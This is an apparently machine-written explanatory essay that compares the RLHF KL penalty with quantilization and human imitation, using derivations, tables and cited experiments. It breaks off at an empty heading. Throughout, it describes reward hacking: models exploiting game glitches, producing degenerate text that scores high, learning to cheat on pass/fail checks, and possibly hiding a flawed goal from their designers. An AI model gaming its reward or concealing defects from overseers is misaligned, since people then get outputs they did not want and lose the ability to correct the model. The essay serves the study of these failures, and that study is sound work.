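# The KL penalty in RLHF as a successor to quantilization and human imitation

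## Human imitation, RLHF and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to produce text that people judge to be good. A separate reward model, fitted to human judgments, scores each output, and a learning algorithm changes the language model to raise its average score. Most implementations also subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model departs from a fixed earlier version of itself. This penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

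Before RLHF was common, AI safety theorists had sketched two designs that, like the KL penalty, keep a system close to a reference. The system could imitate a trusted person, or it could *quantilize*, which means ranking the actions that a trusted distribution might produce and picking at random from the top few percent. Both designs were meant for machines far more capable than any that existed then. The theorists reasoned that people's ordinary actions are rarely catastrophic, so a system that acts in roughly the same way should rarely be catastrophic either. The KL penalty keeps an optimizer close to a model that learned mostly from human writing, which raises the question of whether the same argument applies to the penalty.

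### Why copying people looked safer than maximizing

Theorists often model an ideal agent as a maximizer, which assigns a number to every outcome and takes the action with the highest expected number. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky et al., 2016), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a video game to illustrate the danger of maximizing. If a program that learns by maximizing its score finds a glitch that yields points, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game its programmers cared about. A more capable program finds glitches more easily, so making a program more capable can make the result worse.

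The score in this example is a *proxy reward*, the quantity that training maximizes, and *true utility* is what the designers actually want. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy in ways that leave true utility flat or lower it. (Taylor and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a system that takes control of the mechanism dispensing its reward.)

Strong maximization can be worse than weak when the objective is incomplete. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* gives the example of an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A weak optimizer with the same incomplete goal places ordinary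 trades and never reaches the extremes where the omission matters. Designers also couldn't count on repairing the goal later, since a system that understood their intentions would have a reason to hide the defect from them.

One response is to drop the goal and copy a person. In the agenda's problem of robust human imitation, the system aims only to act as a trusted person would have acted after a chance to reflect. Following the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Taylor and colleagues reason that a system that succeeded would cause no worse outcomes than the trusted person would have caused with the same capabilities. Nobody has to write down what is valuable, because the system relies on the person's judgment. In *New paper: "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems"* (2016), MIRI put the problem in the category of increasing safety by reducing autonomy.

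The research problem is to train a system to answer ordinary-language questions as a particular person would, using a large corpus of questions that person has already answered. The training procedure should come with a statistical guarantee that the system will eventually do this robustly. Taylor and colleagues considered candidate procedures but had no solution. One was to train the system to produce answers that a second network can't distinguish from the human's, but if the second network can judge only grammar and not content, the system learns only to be grammatical. They also doubted that imitation would scale. To imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than the engineering.

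The agenda's problem of mild optimization is how to build a system that pursues its goal without optimizing too hard. A system told to make 1,000 paperclips should make them and stop, whereas a maximizer would keep spending resources to become more certain of the count. Machine learning already had tools for restraining a learner, such as regularization, which penalizes extreme solutions. But Taylor and colleagues thought it was unclear how to regularize against optimizing too hard, because it was unclear how to measure optimization. Accepting any plan that is good enough does not solve the problem either, because the first such plan the system considers may be an extreme one.

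MIRI found Taylor's quantilizer more promising and suggested that its trusted distribution might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. The agent would then be a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The difficulty was finding a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top one percent still contains solutions to the task. A language model trained on human writing is a natural candidate. Within three years, researchers at OpenAI were penalizing departures from such a model, though for different reasons.

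### The RLHF pipeline

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of the whole procedure. The model's task was to write short summaries of Reddit posts.

RLHF starts from a *base model*, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, most of it written by people. Multiplying the model's probabilities for successive tokens gives a probability for any whole text, so the base model is already a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each output in each context.

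Fine-tuning on demonstrations comes next. Stiennon and colleagues filtered a public dataset down to 123,169 posts whose writers had included summaries, and trained the model to predict those summaries. Because this is plain imitation, the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and it pushes the model to reproduce poor summaries as well as good ones.

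Human labelers then choose the better summary from each of many pairs. The *reward model*, a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, learns to score the preferred summary higher. This score is the proxy reward. The difference between two summaries' scores estimates the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other, so a summary that scores 1 higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred.

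In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

where x is a prompt from the dataset D, y is an output, r is the reward model's score, and β sets the price of departing from the *reference policy* π_ref, a model that stays fixed throughout.

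The reference is often a fine-tuned model rather than the base model. Stiennon and colleagues measured the divergence from a model they had fine-tuned on demonstrations. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reference is most often an instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests), and that it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. Keeping a policy near such a reference keeps it near human writing only to the extent that the reference itself is.

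Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had learned only from demonstrations. But Stiennon and colleagues also saw the pattern that the theorists had described. They trained a series of policies against an early version of the reward model, with different values of β, and had labelers judge the summaries. Light optimization improved them. With stronger optimization, labelers' preference for the summaries fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with human preference.

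### What the KL divergence measures

For a single prompt, the divergence in the objective is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The KL divergence measures how much likelier outputs are under the new policy than under the reference. It is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over the new policy's outputs, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

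Suppose the reference produces a certain output 10% of the time, and training raises this to 50% while shrinking all the other outputs in proportion, from a total of 90% to 50%. Half of the time, the policy now gives the favored output, which is 5 times as likely as before, and log 5 is about 1.61. The other half of the time, it gives an output that is 0.56 times as likely as before, with a log of about −0.59. The KL divergence is the average of these logs, 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.51 nats. If β is 0.1, the change increases the training objective only if it raises the average reward by more than about 0.051.

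Training programs estimate the KL divergence from samples instead of summing over all possible texts. The program samples an output from the current policy, computes its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference, and subtracts β times this difference from the reward. The average difference over many samples approaches the KL divergence.

KL divergence is not symmetric, though people loosely call it a "distance", and swapping the two distributions changes what it penalizes. The table gives the divergence in each direction for three changes, again with all other outputs scaled in proportion.

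| Change in one output's probability, from reference to policy | KL(policy ‖ reference), in nats | KL(reference ‖ policy), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| One in a million to 50% | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| 10% to zero | 0.11 | infinite |

RLHF uses the direction in the middle column. It heavily penalizes regularly producing what the reference almost never produces, and only lightly penalizes giving up something the reference does produce. This direction suits an argument that rests on staying within the usual, because the main fear is a bizarre new action, and losing a harmless old one matters much less. Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the opposite direction. As Lambert shows, it minimizes a divergence averaged over the human data, which drives the model to cover everything the data contain.

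### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty came to language models from work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small neural network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. The objective was this reward minus the network's KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original. They took the formalism from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a prior policy.

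Sequence Tutor trained a music-generating network on a hand-written reward while keeping it close to the original network, to preserve what it had learned from real songs and keep its output varied. The paper argues that designers often cannot fully trust a reward they have written by hand and that data alone may carry biases, so it is better not to rely completely on either. Training cut the share of notes in excessively repeated runs from 63% to almost nothing. A comparison network, trained on the same reward but not kept close to the original, chose notes that were about as improbable under the original network as random ones.

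A second experiment in the same paper, on generating drug-like molecules, contains an early case of reward hacking. The network learned to score well by writing a single nitrogen atom over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues supplemented the KL term with penalties for molecules shorter than any in the training data or with longer runs of carbon. The finished system still favored simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average on one measure of drug-likeness dropped from 0.678 to 0.417. Part of their explanation is that carbon was already highly likely under the original network. A KL penalty does little to discourage reward hacking when the original network already gives the exploitative outputs high probability.

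Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty when fine-tuning GPT-2, a large pretrained language model, on a reward learned from human choices. They explicitly followed Jaques and colleagues, and meant the KL term to encourage varied output and to keep the policy from moving far outside the range where the reward model is valid. In tasks where labelers judged only the style of a passage, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

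They also trained a model to continue stories in a positive tone without the KL penalty. The model produced strings of disconnected words that an automatic sentiment classifier rated 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output also produced gibberish, so the penalty's benefit does not come from variety alone.

In the same project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still kept the model near natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues remarked that the output was not gibberish but "maximally bad". The accident shows that a policy can stay close enough to human text to be fluent and still do the worst thing its reward allows, although one unplanned run with a reversed goal does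 not show how often this happens.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues gave a shorter list of reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy exploring and prevents its collapse onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason is closest to the theorists' worry about imperfect goals, but the reasoning differs. The imitation and quantilization proposals rely on the reference's behavior being safe, while Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues stayed near the reference because the reward model is accurate there. A policy could therefore meet their condition by staying near a reference whose behavior nobody had reason to trust.

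None of these papers presents the penalty as a descendant of quantilization. Jaques and colleagues cite control theory, and neither they nor Ziegler and colleagues cite Taylor's work. The main text of Stiennon and colleagues does not mention quantilization either. The two OpenAI papers have looser connections to Taylor's work. Both cite *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which names the 2016 agenda among many sources for its definitions of problems, but not for any penalty. Christiano is an author of both OpenAI papers, and Taylor and colleagues say that conversations with him inspired some of the agenda's topics. At least one person therefore took part in both lines of work, but that is not evidence that one led to the other.

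The KL penalty can be called a successor to quantilization and human imitation in the sense that it fills the same role. Whether it also succeeds them in substance depends on two questions. The first is whether the mathematics is the same, since the KL penalty applies to an average over outputs, while a quantilizer caps how much more likely any single output can become. The second is whether the safety argument still holds when the system is kept close to a language model, often one already fine-tuned, instead of a trusted person.

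## The view that the KL penalty is a form of quantilization

Contributors to AI safety forums have suggested that AI developers now practice quantilization by accident. One of them argued that a pretrained language model is a distribution people know to be reasonably safe, and that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty optimizes over it only to a limited extent, as quantilization was meant to do. Developers added the penalty because the output became incoherent without it, and the safety property was a side effect. The contributor considered the penalty mathematically more elegant than quantilization, but warned that developers who had adopted it by accident might also stop using it.

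The history in this account is about right, but whether the KL penalty does what a quantilizer does is a mathematical question. There is a proof that a quantilizer cannot make any harm much more common than it is under the base distribution, so whether the view is correct depends on how much of that proof also applies to the KL penalty.

### The quantilizer and its cost bound

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution γ over actions, a proxy utility that scores them, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of γ's probability, and samples from those in proportion to γ. With q = 1 it simply imitates γ. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that takes the best action γ could ever produce. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's definition in a form equivalent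 to this:

$$Q_q(a)=\begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the cutoff}\\[2pt] \text{the remaining probability} & \text{if } a \text{ sits at the cutoff}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it}\end{cases}$$

Suppose managers who want to raise a factory's output change the schedule 60% of the time, repair a machine 30% of the time, hire staff 9.9999% of the time, and switch off the safety systems one time in a million. The proxy utility depends only on output, and is highest for switching off the safety systems and second highest for hiring staff. A maximizer switches off the safety systems every time. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps the top 10% of the distribution, which consists of hiring staff and switching off the safety systems, and multiplies their probabilities by 10. It hires staff 99.999% of the time and switches off the safety systems ten times in a million.

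The general proof is short. Every action above the cutoff becomes exactly 1/q times likelier, the action at the cutoff becomes at most 1/q times likelier, and the rest disappear. So Q_q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q_q}[c(a)]=\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\gamma}[c(a)]$$

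According to MIRI, the expected harm from relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from relying on γ, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. A policy's *maximum ratio* is the largest factor by which it makes any single output more likely than γ does. For a q-quantilizer, this is at most 1/q.

The proof uses no information about the cost or the proxy utility. The bound therefore covers harms that the designers never thought of, and it holds even if the proxy ranks actions by how much damage they do. Ziegler and colleagues' model learned to write only sexually explicit text when its reward was reversed. A 0.1-quantilizer with the same reward could have made such text at most ten times as common as in the reference model's output.

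MIRI uses similar reasoning to answer an old objection to agents that settle for a good-enough result. The objection is that such an agent might build a maximizer to do its work, because that is an effective way to get such a result. A quantilizer seldom builds one if that action is rare under γ.

### What the bound assumes

The bound is relative to the trusted distribution γ. If actions drawn from γ cause a disaster once in a thousand times, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one as often as once in ten. One commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from language models, was less worried about the filtering than about the chance that the training distribution was never safe.

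The costs also have to be non-negative, and this assumption is easier to miss. Carey splits true performance into the explicit reward U, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which the designer left out. The demonstrations must be adequate in the sense that I averages at least −k under γ. If I can also never exceed some constant c, then true performance is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q_q}[U(a)]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

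The last term accounts for hidden benefits that the quantilizer may filter out. Suppose that half of people's ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100. The average is zero, so imitation looks harmless. But if the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a 0.1-quantilizer takes only harmful actions and loses 100 every time. With k = 0 and c = 100, the formula allows a loss of up to 900, so it offers no protection here.

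Carey proves that if hidden benefits have no upper limit, no quantilizer with q between 0 and 1 has any guarantee, and only pure imitation does. If instead the hidden harms have a limit and the hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or outright maximizing. MIRI also concedes that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The assumption that hidden benefits are limited seems mild for a short answer to a factual question, which is unlikely to be vastly better than it looks. It is harder to defend for actions whose effects spread for years.

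MIRI also concedes that the guarantee can weaken over repeated decisions. A 0.5-quantilizer at most doubles the probability of any one action, but applied separately to 20 decisions in a row, it can make a particular sequence of actions 2²⁰ (about a million) times more likely. If each decision causes separate harm and the harms add up, the expected total still at most doubles. But a harm that requires a particular combination of actions can become up to 2²⁰ times more likely. A language model answers many prompts and increasingly takes many steps on one task, so it matters whether the bound applies to a token, an answer or a whole project.

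### The optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best way to keep an optimizer near familiar behavior under a particular kind of ignorance. Suppose designers know only that the true cost is never negative and is acceptably low on average under γ. They want a policy whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of γ, whatever the true cost function is. Of all the policies that meet this condition, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility.

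To see why, suppose that a policy makes some action a* more than 1/q times as likely as γ does. If only a* has a positive cost and every other action has zero cost, the policy's expected cost is more than 1/q times that of γ, which violates the condition. A policy can therefore satisfy the condition for every possible cost only if it gives each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Under this cap, a policy maximizes expected proxy utility by giving probability γ(a)/q to the best action, then the second best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

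One forum contributor has used this theorem to argue against the claim that RLHF is quantilization. The contributor thinks the important part of Taylor's work was the proof that designers who can specify a safe policy, but can say almost nothing about the cost, cannot do better than quantilize. In the contributor's view, RLHF already stays close to a safe policy, but that idea was never the important part.

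The objection is right about what was distinctive in the work, but the KL penalty has an optimality property too, since no policy gets a higher expected reward at the same KL divergence. Each method is optimal under a different constraint, so the useful comparison is between the constraints, especially what each allows when the proxy reward is badly wrong.

### The objection that a quantilizer is only a weak optimizer

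Another critic doubted that quantilizers were safe to begin with, arguing in a forum post that a quantilizer is in practice a perfect optimizer whose output can be only about log₂(1/q) bits long. If q is 1/1,024, the limit is about 10 bits. A fixed pseudorandom generator can list strategies in a random order, and about one in 1,024 of them will be in the top 1/1,024 that the quantilizer samples from. An optimizer can name the first such strategy by giving its position in the list, which takes about 10 bits, plus a constant number of bits to describe the generator. So an optimizer with slightly more than 10 bits does at least as well as the quantilizer.

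Conversely, if strategies are random strings of instructions, short strategies come up often, because the instructions after the first few may have no effect. The best 10-bit strategy then accounts for one in 1,024 of all strategies, up to a constant factor, so a slightly stricter quantilizer does at least as well as the 10-bit optimizer. The critic judged quantilizers a failure because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its input and output, and were not satisfied with the idea.

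A reply on the same forum pointed to the choice of distribution. Almost all random motor commands leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands needs an extremely small q to get any coffee, and at that q the cost bound is useless. If people instead steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, a 25% quantilizer over an imitation of those people does better than they do. In the critic's terms, this quantilizer amounts to a human imitator plus an optimizer that contributes 2 bits.

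The reply answers the objection when the distribution is human behavior and q is moderate. The two systems are equivalent only in how well they score on their goal. The cost bound depends on where the candidates come from, and an optimizer that can only choose among four samples of human behavior can only do what is in one of those samples.

### Best-of-n and the KL optimum

Choosing among samples is also the practical way to approximate a quantilizer. *Quantilization*, a forum wiki entry, describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something to build, but a similar method, *best-of-n*, is already in common use. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. An output can be kept only if it is drawn, and the chance that it is among the n draws is at most n times its reference probability. The maximum ratio is therefore at most n,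 and the same cost bound holds with n in place of 1/q.

The best-of-n policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n rises. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the result to a wider class of rewards and to other divergences.

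The KL penalty leads to a third policy. For each prompt, the policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

It multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. (The formula has the same shape as a Bayesian update.)

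| Method | Maximum ratio | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 1/q | ln(1/q) |
| Best-of-n | n | at most ln n − (n−1)/n |
| Optimum of the KL penalty | at most exp(R/β) if rewards span a range R | depends on β and the rewards |

The quantilizer's entries assume that the cutoff falls exactly between two actions. Otherwise both are upper limits.

The three methods behave similarly in favorable conditions, such as when the reward is an output's percentile rank among the reference's outputs, from 0 to 1, and no single output has a noticeable probability. The next table compares the methods in this case, with each set to the KL divergence of best-of-10, about 1.40 nats. The figures follow from the formulas above, and no published source gives them.

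| Method, at 1.40 nats | Maximum ratio | Chance of outscoring a reference output |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 24.6% | 4.1 | 87.7% |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 90.9% |
| Optimum of the KL penalty | 11.0 | 91.0% |

The KL optimum is almost indistinguishable from best-of-10 here, and it makes no output more than about 11 times likelier. This is the best evidence for the view that the penalty is a form of quantilization. But the example depends on the reward being a rank. The KL optimum depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while a quantilizer and best-of-n use only the order of the scores. Those two methods give the top output the same probability whether it beats the runner-up by a million points or by a tiny fraction of a point.

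Sampling also takes a lot of computing power. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a quantilizer built this way needs about 1/q samples to gain log(1/q) bits of optimization, so 1,000 samples yield only about 10 bits. The post concludes that the computing power would probably be better used to train a larger model for longer. It also argues that quantilizing adds little safety at a given level of capability, since each reduction in q weakens the guarantee. A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that do not start from a generative model, not to make generative models safer.

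### When the KL optimum keeps the bound

If the reward has a limited range, the KL optimum has a quantilizer-style guarantee of its own. Let every reward lie between m and m + R. Then no output's factor exceeds exp((m+R)/β). Z is an average of such factors, so it is at least exp(m/β). Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}\;\le\;\frac{e^{(m+R)/\beta}}{e^{m/\beta}}=e^{R/\beta}$$

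The expected value of any non-negative cost under the optimal policy is therefore at most exp(R/β) times its expected value under the reference policy. A quantilizer with q = exp(−R/β) has the same guarantee.

The usefulness of this limit depends on β. With a range of 1 and β = 1, no output becomes more than about 2.7 times as likely. With β = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000, and with β = 0.01 it has 44 digits, which is too large to rule anything out. The limit can also be far above the true maximum. In the percentile example, it is about 63,000 when the true maximum is 11, because so many outputs score nearly as well as the best one that none of them can take much of the probability. The limit is nearly exact when only a single rare output scores highly, such as an exploit that the reference almost never produces.

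The view is strongest when the reward is always 0 or 1, as when it checks whether an answer is correct. All passing outputs have the same reward, so the KL optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the reference passes a fraction s of the time, that factor cannot exceed 1/s, however small β is. For example, if the reference passes 5% of the time, no output becomes more than 20 times likelier. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the reference restricted to outputs that pass, which is exactly a quantilizer with q = s. The bound gives weak protection only on problems that the reference almost never passes. If it passes once in a million attempts, and does so by cheating, the optimum may cheat nearly every time.

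Mroueh notes that the scores of learned reward models have no built-in upper limit, because the last layer can output any number, so R may not exist.

The derivation also describes the optimal policy, which training may not reach. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n achieved a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which suggests that the learning algorithms stop short of the optimum. The training objective does not cap the ratio for a policy that isn't optimal.

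Carey raises a related worry about methods that add an imitation term to a reward. A system that picks the single action with the best weighted sum can incur unbounded losses, because it may put all its probability on an action that γ almost never takes. This criticism applies only partly to the KL penalty, which depends on the log of the policy's own probability as well as the reference's, and so favors spreading probability over many outputs. In a continuous action space, a policy that always took one action would have an infinite KL divergence.

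### What a KL budget allows

Developers often describe how far a model has moved by its KL divergence alone, and a *KL budget* caps that divergence at a set number of nats. A budget gives much less protection than a quantilizer with the same divergence. The table shows how likely a harmful output can become under each method if the reference produces it once in a million times. These figures are again original calculations from the definitions, not published results.

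| KL divergence | Highest probability under a quantilizer | Highest probability under a KL budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.1 in a million | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 2.7 in a million | 9.5% |
| 5 nats | 148 in a million | 41% |
| 10 nats | 2.2% | 76% |

The quantilizer's figures are one in a million times the maximum ratio, which is e raised to the number of nats. For the budget, the cheapest way to raise the harmful output's probability to x is to shrink all other outputs in proportion. The highest possible x therefore solves

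$$x\ln\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}=\text{budget},\qquad p=10^{-6}$$

At a KL divergence of 1 nat, the policy's probability of producing the harmful output, x, is about 0.095. This is 95,000 times the original probability, and the natural log of 95,000 is about 11.5. The KL divergence is the average of these logs, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so the harmful output adds only 0.095 × 11.5, or about 1.09. The other outputs are each slightly less likely than before and subtract about 0.09, which brings the total to 1 nat.

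The gap arises because KL divergence is an average, while the quantilizer's cap applies to every output. In terms of the bits objection, a quantilizer uses the same number of bits on every action it might take, whereas a policy under a KL budget can use almost none most of the time and the whole budget on one rare output. Over a 200-token answer, 1 nat averages 0.005 nats per token, so the average divergence would give little warning.

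A budget that averages over prompts is even looser. An average of 0.1 nats allows 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred, with no change on the others. On those prompts, the probability of the harmful output could reach 76%.

The reward model's errors can also be large when the divergence is small. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a bound on the reward model's error under the new policy that grows with the square root of the ratio averaged over the new policy's outputs. At 1 nat, that square root is at most about 1.6 for a quantilizer, but it is about 95 for the budgeted policy in the table.

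The table shows what a KL budget permits. The optimal policy under a KL penalty reaches that result only if the harmful output's reward is high enough, but a moderate mistake by the reward model is enough for that. If all other outputs score the same, the policy produces the harmful one 9.5% of the time when its reward is about 11.6β higher. With β = 0.1, that is 1.16 points, which on the scale Stiennon and colleagues used means the reward model predicts that people would prefer the harmful output 76% of the time. This is close to the worst case, because in practice other outputs would score well too and take up some of the probability.

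The KL penalty does have a worst-case guarantee, under a stronger assumption about costs. By a standard result in probability theory, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, if the average of exp(c/β) under the reference is at most K, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\ln K$$

The policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence is therefore the best one for a designer who wants to guard against every cost that meets this condition. This result is the counterpart of Taylor's theorem, which requires the designer to know that the average cost under the reference is low. For the KL version, the designer has to know that the average of the exponential of the cost is low, which means that large costs must be exponentially rare.

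Catastrophes are unlikely to meet that condition. With K = 2, a harm that the reference causes once in a million times meets it only if the harm is at most 13.8β, or about 1.4 points when β is 0.1. Covering a harm of 1,000 points would require a β of about 72, and the policy would then hardly move from the reference. A 0.1-quantilizer needs no such adjustment, because it raises the expected harm from 0.001 points to at most 0.01.

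## The view that the penalty conditions a model of human text

The optimum of the KL penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward, much as Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, therefore treat the reference model as a prior over texts, the reward as evidence about which texts people want, and training as a way to approximate the posterior. The result would be a model of the same body of text, conditioned on the text being good.

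### Why reward alone leads to collapse

Without the penalty, the objective is the average reward. If one output scores higher than all the others, the optimal policy produces it every time, because moving probability to it from any other output raises the average. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*, and cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation that reports less fluent and less varied text. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues (2021), the reward was 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Repeating the word did not increase the reward, but the model ended up mentioning Paris as often as possible.

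Collapse is a separate problem from reward hacking, because it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the learning algorithm explored every possible text. The two are easy to confuse in practice because they can occur together. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty, their model produced degenerate strings of disconnected words that the reward model also scored wrongly.

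A chess program that has found the best move should play it every time, so collapse is desirable in a decision-maker. Korbak and colleagues count it as a flaw in a language model because a model of text should capture a varied distribution. They concede that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may want only the best one. But they argue that the full distribution is useful even then, because it shows how uncertain the model is, and because methods that draw on many samples often give better results than the single most likely output.

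Commenters on an AI safety forum disagreed about the premise. One argued that the best output is not random, and that a developer who wants ten different samples should reward variety directly instead of staying close to web text. Someone replied that the disagreement came from different views of what a language model is for. Closeness to the text is only a means to an end if the model is a decision-maker that happened to learn from text, but it may be valuable in itself if the model is a store of human knowledge and common sense. Another commenter defended closeness as safer, because people may never be able to give reliable feedback on some questions, and a model that stays near existing data has less room to exploit bad feedback.

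The argument from variety is weakest for a model that operates software over many steps, because its outputs are actions. The argument from unreliable feedback applies both to such a model and to one that only produces text.

### Deriving the target

The Bayesian account rests on an identity that takes only a few lines to prove. For a single prompt, let the target distribution π*(y) be the KL optimum, π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

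$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Now substitute this into the training objective:

$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi)&=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]\\&=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]\\&=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\end{aligned}$$

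The reference cancels in the last step. The term β log Z does not depend on the policy, so raising the objective is the same as lowering the policy's divergence from the target. That divergence is zero only when the policy equals the target, so the target is the unique optimum. Statisticians call this kind of fitting *variational inference*. They approximate a posterior by finding the distribution in a family that has the smallest KL divergence from it.

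To see why the target is a posterior, suppose that the reward is the log of the probability that a reader would find a text inoffensive. With β = 1, the factor e^r is that probability, and the formula for the target is Bayes' rule for the probability of a text given that the reader finds it inoffensive. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. With β = 0.1, the factor is the same probability raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent readers had all found the text inoffensive. The factor for a text with a 99% chance of being found inoffensive is 1.1 times the factor for a text with a 90% chance when β is 1, and 2.6 times when β is 0.1.

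Most rewards do not have such a clear interpretation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on using AI systems as predictors instead of agents, recommends computing the reward as the log of a probability that a person has estimated, so that developers know what they are conditioning on. Where that isn't possible, it recommends at least bounding the reward, which limits the size of the update.

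Korbak and colleagues also use the derivation to separate two ways training can fail. Developers may choose a bad target, or choose a good one and fail to reach it. Filtering can also reach a target of this kind, without training, by discarding unacceptable samples from the reference and drawing again.

They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the problem. Their evidence is that maximizing reward without the KL term leads to collapse, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a KL divergence in the opposite direction and is not equivalent to maximizing any reward, gets results comparable to those of reinforcement learning with the KL term. This is good evidence that matching a distribution is what preserves the quality of the text, but it doesn't show whether the distribution is safe to match.

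### Pass/fail rewards

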